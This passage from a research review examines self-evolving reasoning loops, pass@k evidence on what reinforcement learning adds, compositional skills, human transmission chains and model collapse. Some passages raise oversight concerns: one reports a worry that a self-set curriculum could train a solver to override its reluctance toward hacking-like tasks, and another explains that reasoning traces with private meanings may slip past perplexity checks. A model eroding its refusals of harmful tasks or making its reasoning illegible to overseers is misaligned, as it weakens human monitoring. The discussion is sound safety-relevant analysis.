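The challenger also began to repeat itself. Li and colleagues sorted questions by their underlying mathematical task and found that the five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed this because it compares wording, so a challenger can reuse a task by changing the numbers and rephrasing the text. The penalty treated the most common type in the fifth round as 22 separate groups.

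*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) also describes a loss of diversity after a few rounds, even when the questions still look different on the surface. Its remedy tracks which areas of mathematics have been covered across all rounds and steers the questioner towards neglected ones. Models trained this way scored 3.98 and 3.68 points higher on two mathematics tests than those trained with R-Zero.

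Generated problems can also become repetitive when the answers come from running code. In *EVE* (2026), the challenger writes this code as programs that transform images. When the researchers removed the reward for diversity, the transformations became repetitive, and the overall score after three rounds fell from 70.48 to 69.40. That is a much smaller drop than R-Zero's, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

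Absolute Zero's problems became more complex and varied during training, even though variety was not part of the reward. The measures compared program structure and the spread of answers, so they can't detect when two differently built programs give practice in the same idea. R-Zero's penalty missed the same kind of repetition.

### Harder questions or worse answers

When a model trains on questions it writes itself, a fall in its accuracy can be a sign of progress. In *EvoVid* (2026), a model writes questions about videos. The base model's accuracy fell from 33.0% on the first round's questions to 13.5% on the third round's, so the questions seemed to be getting harder. Each later solver did better than the one before it on the same questions, and accuracy on the third set reached 22.0%.

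When labels come from a majority vote, harder questions lead to more wrong labels. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a fall in R-Zero's label accuracy from 79% to 63%, and a fall from 72% to 61% over three rounds for a similar system that works with images. *AERO* (2026) found that majority votes were right only 35.06% of the time by the last of five rounds, and calls the decline a natural consequence of moving to harder problems.

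Harder problems alone can't explain R-Zero's decline in later rounds, because practising on harder material should not make a model worse at a fixed set of tests. Li and colleagues also checked the vote on valid questions only, and by the tenth round it was right 2.06% of the time. At that point the solver earned almost all its reward for repeating its own mistakes, the failure Pope had in mind when he wrote about physics cranks. Model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on generated text, is a related problem, but in R-Zero a reward reinforces the errors.

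### Repairs and other kinds of check

R-Quest, the method Li and colleagues propose, adds two checks. Before the loop starts, they train the solver to reply "invalid" when a question is flawed. If more than half of its replies to a question are "invalid", the questioner loses reward. For the second check, a frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the same batch and rejects it if any of them is the same type of task. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch has about a 43% chance of passing, compared with about 6% if its type makes up 30%.

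With both the validity and novelty checks, between 94.5% and 97.5% of the questions were valid from the fourth round to the tenth. The five most common question types made up 24% of training questions in the fifth round. Scores peaked in the last round. When Li and colleagues removed the validity check, performance collapsed late in training. Removing the novelty check caused a milder decline.

R-Quest is not fully self-taught, since GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver to spot bad questions. A small share of those examples stayed in the training mix throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the validity of the resulting questions, so the validity figure of 94.5% to 97.5%, unlike the mathematics test scores, partly measures agreement with the teacher model.

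| System | Source of the answers | Length of run | Change in average score | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (Coder, 7 billion) | Python | 500 steps | 40.2 to 50.4 | Still improving after 200 steps on tasks like those in training |
| R-Zero, as run by Li and colleagues | Majority vote | 10 rounds | 46.17 to 49.10 at best | Fell to 34.60 |
| R-Quest | Majority vote, after checks on validity and novelty | 10 rounds | 46.17 to 51.92 | Best in the last round |
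| EVE (4 billion) | Executed code | 3 rounds | 57.54 to 58.82 | Improved across rounds |

Only the R-Zero and R-Quest scores are directly comparable. Vote-based training can also avoid R-Zero's decline over a few rounds. *R-Diverse*, which uses a separate code-writing model to measure repetition, reports a steady rise from 49.18 to 56.46 over five rounds. On the 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues used, its best score in five rounds was 49.82, less than a point above R-Zero's.

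SPIRAL replaces written questions with games that a model plays against itself. The rules determine who wins, so no vote is needed to judge the result. Difficulty also adjusts automatically, because an equally strong opponent wins about half the time. But people choose the games, and skill at a game may not transfer to other tasks. SPICE draws problems from human documents, which give the questioner new subjects and something outside the model to check answers against. *LongZero* (2026) notes that researchers have also extended self-set problems to agents. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes queries for a model that searches for information, and the trained model matches or exceeds strong baselines trained on curated questions.

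*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps a little human input and alternates quickly between five training steps for the challenger and ten for the solver. The solver's reward drops sharply whenever a new batch of questions arrives.

### Who sets the agenda

Mesoudi and Thornton's extended criteria for cumulative culture include inventions that create new goals. A model that invents its own problems seems closer to meeting this criterion than one that works through an exam paper. In Absolute Zero, though, people still largely decide what kinds of problems the model invents. They chose the three task types and wrote a prompt telling the model to produce programs that finish within ten seconds and require long chains of reasoning.

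Most of the gain did not depend on training the model to propose problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and relied on prompting for new problems, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 45.4, achieving about four-fifths of the full gain. Without training, the proposer could still draw on the prompt, the store of earlier problems and what the base model already knew about programming exercises from human text.

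The reward depends only on difficulty. People usually work on a problem because they need the answer, because it bears on other problems or because they find it beautiful. One problem printed in the Absolute Zero paper shows what can happen without such reasons. The proposer describes a puzzle about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, but its program uses only the length of the list. A final step, described as transforming every element, changes nothing. The problem passes the Python check because the program runs and always gives the same output. Zhao and colleagues also found that proposed programs were on average slightly more convoluted than the solver's programs for the same job.

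Exercises with no use of their own can still be good practice, as scales are for musicians. Training on Absolute Zero's puzzles improved scores on tests that people wrote. A commenter in *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, an online discussion of the paper, doubted that a large supply of new problems was necessary. The commenter cited an experiment in which training on one or two questions, repeated for up to 2,000 steps, worked nearly as well as training on thousands.

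Another commenter raised a more specific worry about letting the model choose. A solver might fail at a task because it finds the task distasteful, for example because it resembles hacking. Under the learnability reward, a task that the solver refuses three times in four would earn the proposer the same reward as one that it gets wrong that often. The proposer could then learn to write such tasks, and the solver could learn to overcome its reluctance. Earlier experiments give this worry some support, since models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. But nobody in the discussion reported seeing this happen in a self-set curriculum, and a base model with little training in refusal would have less reluctance to begin with.

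Human communities have some protection against a narrow agenda because many people choose problems for different reasons, and a question that interests only one person is unlikely to spread. A single questioner with a single reward lacks this protection, and requiring it to be original doesn't fully replace it. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of novelty comparisons from eight to sixteen, the questions became more varied but the solver did worse. They suspect that the stricter test blocked harder versions of familiar problems. In Derex's terms, the test may have suppressed the gradual tuning of a design as well as mere repetition.

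The choice of problems could also affect how readable the solutions stay. Human text contains many worked solutions to problems like the baker's, so a model that practises on such problems can reuse a familiar style. It contains much less about programs that shuffle numbers with no practical purpose. The printed traces from Absolute Zero are still mostly plain English, often with the steps of a plan written as comments in the code. But the runs lasted only 500 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure legibility over time.

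## How much comes from the base model and how much from the loop

The comparison with culture depends on where a trained model's skills come from. If a self-taught loop only brings out what the model already learned from human text, the model should stay fairly humanlike, but nothing would accumulate, because the loop would stop producing gains once it had found everything useful. If the loop adds new skills and builds on them, it meets more of the conditions for cumulative growth that Byrnes listed, but its new methods may not be human ones. Someone who expects both accumulation and human habits needs a middle case, in which models build new skills from old ones in ways people can follow.

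### What pass@k measures

Researchers have mostly argued about this using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will almost always look incapable of solving it if tested only once. With 100 tries, its chance of at least one success is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

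In practice, researchers record $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the record are all wrong. If 2 of 10 recorded attempts are correct, the estimate for pass@5 is 78%. A test score is the average of these estimates over all the problems.

The base model should catch up with the trained model as $k$ grows if training only makes existing solutions more common, but not if training adds skills.

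The test can't prove that a skill was absent, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. Even 3,000 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below 0.1%. A "new" skill therefore has to mean one too rare to find within some chosen number of attempts.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem ($k$), but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

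The table follows one run that started from a Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters. The scores are for competition mathematics problems that the model did not train on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell by about 5 percentage points.

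An invented test with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. At $k=1$, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. At $k=100$, the trained model averages 50% and the base model about 93%.

Training can make the model lose its ability to solve the second problem without penalising a correct answer to it. At a 2% success rate, all eight attempts in a group fail about 85% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, rewards on other problems change the model's behaviour and can make a rare approach disappear.

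Critics of pass@k argue that a model can reach correct answers by guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the traces behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same reversal. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, although the hand checks covered few problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies that reached more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning with measures that take the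 reasoning into account.

One of Yue and colleagues' checks bears directly on readability. They measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's responses, using perplexity. If the base model gives the successive tokens of a response the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_T$, the perplexity is

$$(p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}.$$

A low perplexity means the text is unsurprising to the base model. The trained model's responses had some of the lowest values, which suggests that training had not made its writing strange. But the check covered only 16 responses to each of two problems, and perplexity is an average over all the tokens, so it could easily miss a few words with private meanings. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, a single word to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

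A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher than its own base model at every $k$ tested. Learning from a stronger model thus added something that self-training had not, which fits the emphasis on social learning in theories of culture.

### Whether longer training changes the result

The models that Yue and colleagues tested may not have practised for long enough. In 2025, an Nvidia project called ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer, combining GRPO with a KL penalty, periodic replacement of the reference model and other measures to keep the attempts varied. The researchers concluded that such training can expand what a model is able to solve.

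Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models with thousands of attempts per question. Half of this team had also worked on ProRL. Their results varied by task:

| Task | Attempts per question | Before ProRL | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
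| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In graph colouring, the model succeeded occasionally before training and reliably afterwards. In leg counting, training raised single-attempt accuracy, but the model could no longer find some solutions that the earlier model could. On a third group of tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 points, the trained model still outperformed the earlier one at the largest number of attempts tested, which supports ProRL's claim.

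Over roughly 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved and lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Larger models from other projects lost far fewer, but still lost more than they gained. ProRL also began with a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it doesn't show what long practice does to a bare base model.

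Wu and colleagues caution that over thousands of attempts, a checker that occasionally accepts a wrong answer can distort results. They also compare whole training recipes, so their results can't show which part of a recipe causes a gain or loss.

A little outside help can let a model solve more problems than it could before training. Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's traces for 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five models. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Practice can make an approach reliable once a model has seen it, but in this experiment the approach had to come from the teacher.

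### Habits that were already there

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by Liu and colleagues, found that R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already produced reflective passages like the "aha moment" before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may still have made them more frequent.

Such habits may also determine how much a model can gain. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more than Llama. It already tended to check its work and backtrack from failed attempts, which Llama seldom did. After Llama was trained on a few examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

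In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of amplification in a small model, using training text they fully controlled. The model had to multiply a list of values, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples included the running product, and the rest gave only the answer. With lists of 50 values, the model learned to write out the running product but usually gave only an answer, which was right about half the time. After millions of examples, its most likely response was still no more accurate than chance. Reinforcement learning then raised that response's accuracy to 100% within a few updates.

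The arithmetic is the same as for a style that spreads through filtering. If long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, each round of keeping only correct answers doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting at 1 to 3, the odds become 2 to 3 and then 4 to 3, so long answers are in the majority after two rounds. The human-like method was already in the training text, but the model did not use it reliably until it was rewarded for correct answers. Bringing out an existing skill can therefore be a large practical improvement.

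In *Spurious Rewards*, another 2025 study, Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics. Its score on a set of competition problems still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The researchers traced the gain to the training algorithm, which tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often. This model often reasoned in computer code, which usually helped. Llama and other models did not show the same gains, so conclusions drawn from Qwen alone may not hold for other models.

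Other methods reach similar scores with little or no training. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) leaves the base model unchanged and samples from a sharpened version of its distribution, which favours whole responses to which the model already assigns high probability. If one response is twice as likely as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely. On several tests, this method matched or came close to reinforcement learning, but it used more computation per answer. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris and colleagues trained just 13 added parameters and brought a Qwen2.5 model to about 91% on GSM8K. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 26 bytes, far too little to store much knowledge of arithmetic, so they must mostly redirect knowledge that the model already has. However, GSM8K is easy by current standards, and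 harder skills might need larger changes.

Some of the early gain comes from formatting rather than reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that formatting changed first and that about 86% of the total change in the model's internal features happened within 50 steps. Accuracy later rose from 30% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau. In a separate test on 29 problems that a model got right only after training, the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

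These findings favour the view that models stay humanlike. But base models are also trained on garbled web pages, mixed-language posts and private shorthand, so a habit that later training brings out can come from human text and still be hard to read.

### New combinations of old skills

Many of these studies tested models on mathematics already covered in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that a fair test of whether a skill is new requires knowing what the model learned before. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them uninformative names such as "func_16". They first trained a model on what each function did, then hid the definitions and asked for the result of applying one function to the output of another.

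Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training included combined pairs, the model learned to handle new pairs and longer chains that it had never practised. The ability also carried over to the game Countdown, provided the model already had the basic skills for it. Expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions, did not produce this generalisation. One self-taught loop can apparently build a skill that another does not, even when the problems are similar.

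Yuan and colleagues think earlier pass@k comparisons were misleading because they used tasks on which the base model already did well. On their own easy problems, the base model caught up with the trained model, as in the earlier comparisons. On chains of three or more functions, the trained model stayed well ahead at large $k$, according to a 2025 commentary also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

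Other experiments agree that practice on combinations helps:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems was 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.
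- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models succeeded with trees of unfamiliar shapes and with more numbers than they had practised on, although some lopsided trees remained difficult.
- *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial language for which the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Imitation of filtered solutions improved early and then levelled off.

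Training a model on separate skills is a poor substitute for training it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on individual mathematical skills until accuracy on them was often above 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that transfer worked better in the other direction, with practice on combined tasks also improving the separate skills. But a model still has to learn the separate skills first. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that learned the separate skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning scored 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10.5% for supervised training directly on combined examples.

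There is less evidence that a loop can invent a new basic method. *OMEGA* reports accuracy near zero on most problems that required a different strategy from the one practised. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models arithmetic in an invented number system with 11 elements. Some problems were easiest to solve forwards from the starting number, and others backwards from the result. A model that had learned both methods reached at least 95% after reinforcement learning on longer problems, mainly because it learned which method to use for which problem. Models that knew only one method got better at using it but levelled off at about 60% or 50%, and none discovered the other method.

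Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, are also more sceptical about combinations. In their programming tasks, models learned to combine functions from well-chosen worked examples, and reinforcement learning maintained this ability without extending it to deeper combinations. Differences in tasks and starting skills may explain some of the disagreement between these studies.

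On balance, reinforcement learning can build new skills from old ones if the training rewards combining them. This matters for the comparison with culture because recombination is one of the extended criteria that Mesoudi and Thornton found only in humans. It also makes the optimist's middle case plausible. A long chain of familiar steps can solve a new problem and still be readable, at least if the model writes the steps in familiar words.

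### Open mathematical problems

Controlled experiments mostly use small models and short training runs. Open mathematical problems offer a harder test of novelty, because the model had no complete solution to learn from. One well-documented case from 2026 concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {3, 6, 10} is not, because 3 divides 6. In 1966, Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi made a conjecture about how large a certain sum over a primitive set can be when all its members are large. It is number 1196 in a catalogue of Erdős's questions.

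Jared Lichtman, who had earlier proved a related conjecture, had worked on this one for years. An autonomous run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced the initial proof. According to Lichtman, earlier work had followed Erdős's 1935 paper in translating the problem from analysis into probability. The model kept to the language of analysis and used the von Mangoldt function $\Lambda$, which equals $\log p$ for any power of a prime $p$ and zero for every other number. The function satisfies

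$$\sum_{q \mid n}\Lambda(q)=\log n,$$

where the sum runs over the divisors $q$ of $n$. For $n=12$, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute $\log 2$, $\log 3$ and $\log 2$, which add up to $\log 12$.

Lichtman, Terence Tao and several other mathematicians reviewed and reworked the argument and published it with further results. AI tools also wrote formal versions of proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each logical step mechanically. People still had to judge whether the approach was new and interesting. Tao thought it had revealed a closer link between two areas of mathematics than earlier work had made explicit, and that this was worth more than solving one problem.

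The researchers report that GPT-5.4 Pro found the initial proofs of two theorems in autonomous runs. It assisted with another theorem, for which people supplied a central construction and suggested two of the supporting results. The published proofs are the human authors' versions.

This is much stronger evidence of novelty than a higher benchmark score, because specialists who knew the literature had missed the approach. But $\Lambda$ is a standard tool of number theory, so the proof fits the pattern of combining known parts in new ways. Lichtman compared the approach to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of human taste and convention, which suggests that the model did not simply follow the habits of human mathematicians. Mathematicians could still understand the result and build on it, but they were working from a written proof, and its clarity doesn't show that the reasoning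 trace behind it was equally clear.

The case also doesn't show that self-taught training produced the ability. GPT-5.4 Pro's skill could come from mathematical papers in its pretraining text, solutions written by experts, other models' traces, reinforcement learning or a long time to work on the problem. Time alone can matter a great deal. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares a Claude model without extended reasoning to a later one with it. Reinforcement learning gave some improvement at the same trace length, but most of the gain came with traces about 30 times as long. Training had made those longer traces useful, so the effects of training and time are hard to separate even with good data.

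Outsiders rarely have that data. Ord notes that companies often keep training curves confidential and say little about how much computation they spend on reinforcement learning. Outsiders would also need to know the training mixture before they could attribute a particular proof to a self-taught loop. A developer could test this by giving the same open problem to the base model, a version trained only on worked solutions, and the final model, with the same number of attempts and trace length limit for each.

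## Experiments on cultural transmission between learners

Most self-training experiments repeatedly train one model or near-copies of it. To test the comparison with culture more directly, researchers need a series of learners, each of whom starts without the skill and learns part of it from the previous learner. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind with people, and their results provide a baseline for machines.

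### Chains of people

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, taught people an "alien" language with one written word for each of 27 pictures. The pictures showed every combination of three shapes, three colours and three movements. The first words were random strings of syllables. Each person studied 14 of the words and then typed a word for each picture, and the next person learned from a new selection of those answers. Each of the four chains had ten people, and no participant guessed that they were learning from someone else's answers.

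The languages became much easier to learn. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between one person's words and the next person's fell by 0.75. Some later participants reproduced the whole language perfectly, although they had studied only about half of it. By the eighth generation of one chain, everything that moved horizontally was called "tuge", everything that spiralled was called "poi", and the word for a bouncing object depended on its shape. The final languages had between two and five different words each.

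These languages were easy to pass on but poor for communication. In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues therefore filtered the training words. If a word stood for several pictures, the next learner saw it with only one of them. The chains now ended with between 12 and 23 words, and the languages still became easier to learn. In one language, nearly every word had a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for movement. The learners didn't know about the filter. Transmission alone had made the languages learnable, but keeping them useful took a separate pressure, which in a self-taught loop comes from the verifier.

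In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) studied written advice, which is closer to a reasoning trace. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, and after each game edited the message they had received and passed it on. Part of their pay depended on how well the next player did. The first players completed almost 20 levels in all, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. The median message grew from two sentences to six.

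About 20% of the edits were deletions, and better players edited more. If a player failed on the first level, the advice usually survived, so the next player could still do well. Tessler and colleagues point out that an editable message is itself a ratchet. People who had to write their advice from scratch might not have accumulated as much.

The researchers also compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain and the average lone player reached the same level after about the same number of lives. The chains therefore accumulated knowledge, but they didn't meet the stricter condition in some definitions of cumulative culture, that the knowledge exceed what one individual could learn. Their main advantage was overcoming each player's limited number of lives, a limit that a model in continuous training doesn't have.

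### Generations of reinforcement learners

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether dividing learning into generations helps machines that could instead keep learning without a break. The experiments predate the recent growth of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the learners were small networks, not language models. The three tasks were to predict a hidden sequence of digits, to visit goals on a grid in the right order while seeing only nearby squares, and to find a short route between cities without full information about the cities' locations.

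New learners could watch members of the previous generation at work, but less often with each trial. In a life of four trials, the chance of seeing a predecessor at any moment was 1 in the first trial, then 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A learner could copy at first but had to act alone in the last trial. Its behaviour then became the example for the next generation. Learners received no reward specifically for copying.

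Cook and colleagues built two versions:

- Accumulation in weights: a lifetime is a whole training run. Each generation starts from random parameters and learns partly by watching the one before.
- Accumulation in context: the parameters stay fixed after an initial training phase. A lifetime is one episode, and what a learner discovers is held only in its internal memory.

The experiments compared $G$ generations of $T$ steps each with one lifetime of $G \times T$ steps. In the weights version of the digit task, learners did better after one round of accumulation than a single learner trained for the length of five generations. On the route task, they needed two rounds to outperform the single learner, and later rounds added less. In-context accumulation also outperformed single lifetimes. For the route task, though, the only comparison shown is with a learner trained on short episodes, because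 the one trained on long episodes made no meaningful progress.

Cook and colleagues attribute the advantage to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to settle too early on what it learned first. A new learner has no earlier learning to overcome. Resetting the last two layers of a single learner's network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best. Some of the benefit therefore comes from restarting, regardless of what the predecessor teaches. Selection may also contribute, because each generation had between three and eight members and in some tasks the researchers chose the best one as the example. The formula for equal experience counts only the length of the lifetimes, not the number of members.

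During the initial training for the in-context version, learners watched an "oracle" that could see the hidden answers but made deliberate errors. On the digit task, training with a very accurate oracle led to less accumulation later, which Cook and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on copying. Learners trained with a very unreliable oracle did not develop the habit of learning from others. The grid task required a more accurate oracle, but still an imperfect one.

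### A population of language models

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, applied the idea of a ratchet to language models. The system, called POLIS, uses a mixed population of models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters:

1. A generator produces mathematics problems near the limit of what the population can solve.
2. Each model answers independently, and all the others check its answer. A single rejection is enough to discard it.
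3. The models rank the accepted solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
4. Once 1,024 accepted solutions have accumulated, the models fine-tune on them. Zhuang calls this internalisation.

The table gives average scores on four tests: MATH500, GSM8K, AIME 2024 and the science test GPQA Diamond. The isolated methods train one model without a population.

| Model | Before training | STaR | Best isolated method | POLIS |
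|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4, 1 billion | 31.6 | 35.7 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 37.0 | 41.2 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 47.9 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 51.8 | 52.9 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

Zhuang then removed one part at a time. The population's average fell from 54.8 to 45.5 without internalisation, to 47.8 without the quality ranking, and to 49.6 without the shared memory. Removing peer verification, so that the models learned from one another's unchecked answers, lowered the average most, to 37.8. The same four models had averaged about 41.5 before any training.

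Unanimous checking can work because checkers that err independently seldom all accept the same wrong answer. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and each of three checkers accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the checkers err independently, all three accept 51% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones, so 95% of what enters the memory is correct. If they always make the same mistakes, only 73% is correct. This is a reason to mix models from different developers, and Zhuang found that a mixed population improved faster than one of similar models. R-Zero's solver voted on its own answers, so it had no protection against shared errors.

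The results come from a single-author study with small models, and some are less impressive than they sound. Zhuang cites a 63% improvement on AIME for the smallest model, but its score rose only from 3.0% to 4.9%, or from about one problem in 30 to one and a half. Having every model check every answer also uses more computation, and the comparison with isolated methods reports scores but not the computation used. The quality ranking is the part of POLIS closest to the cultural requirement that others can learn from a solution. But the judges were models, so the ranking doesn't show whether people found the chosen solutions clear.

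### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Chains can also lose knowledge. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which text from one generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data. Rare content disappears first. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

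This can happen even if every model imitates its training data perfectly. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text out of 1,000, and each generation trains on 1,000 texts sampled from the previous one. The chance that none of the new texts contains the phrase is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Once the phrase is missing from a training set, a perfect imitator never writes it again. Over enough generations, these chance losses remove all but one kind of text.

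Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Training on Wikipedia articles reduced its perplexity on human-written test text from 115 to 34, where lower is better. They then had it write continuations of the articles, trained the next generation on these, and repeated this for later generations. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when the later training sets contained no original text, but only slightly when each generation kept a random 10% of it.

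Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more text that it would never have produced. Each generation in this experiment started from the same model rather than from its predecessor. STaR and ReST-EM restart similarly, so restarting may limit drift without restoring what the training texts have lost.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) published the strongest reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, in the same year. They argued that new text on the web adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories, each from scratch. Errors on test stories grew with each generation when generated stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to everything that came before. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because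 errors still grew, though more slowly, when each replacement set was as large as the accumulated one.

Their mathematical analysis of a simpler model, a straight-line fit to noisy data, shows how much the choice matters. After $n$ generations, the error from repeated fitting grows in proportion to

- $n$, if new data replace the old;
- $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$, if they replace the old but each set is larger than the last;
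- at most $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}$, if all data accumulate.

For 100 generations, these sums are 100, about 5.2 and about 1.6. The last sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however long the chain.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment, so the result shows that keeping the starting text preserves its character, whoever wrote it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that when data accumulates, the growing share of generated data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to add new real data in every round.

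More recent work uses stronger models. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Gemma 3 in a chain where each round adds one new portion of authentic text and the current model rewrites all the earlier portions. Changing the training loss reduced the damage on tests of mathematics, logic and factual recall. Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. A 2026 review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describes collapse as highly sensitive to even very small shares of generated text, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

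Self-taught loops differ from these chains because a verifier removes wrong answers. But an outcome reward doesn't protect a rare word or an unusual method that isn't needed for the answer. Many loops also replace earlier data more than they accumulate it. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, for example, used only the model's latest attempts, so human text could influence it only through what the parameters still held.

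### Seeded iterated learning

Drift in wording was a problem well before reasoning models. When two networks played cooperative games, "is it a cat?" became "is cat?", and "an old teaching" came to mean "an old man". In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) borrowed a remedy from experiments like those of Kirby and colleagues.

The main test by Lu and colleagues was a translation game. A sender translated French captions into English, and a receiver translated the English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. The game then rewarded them only for good German, so the English could change in any way that helped the receiver. They scored the English and the German with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

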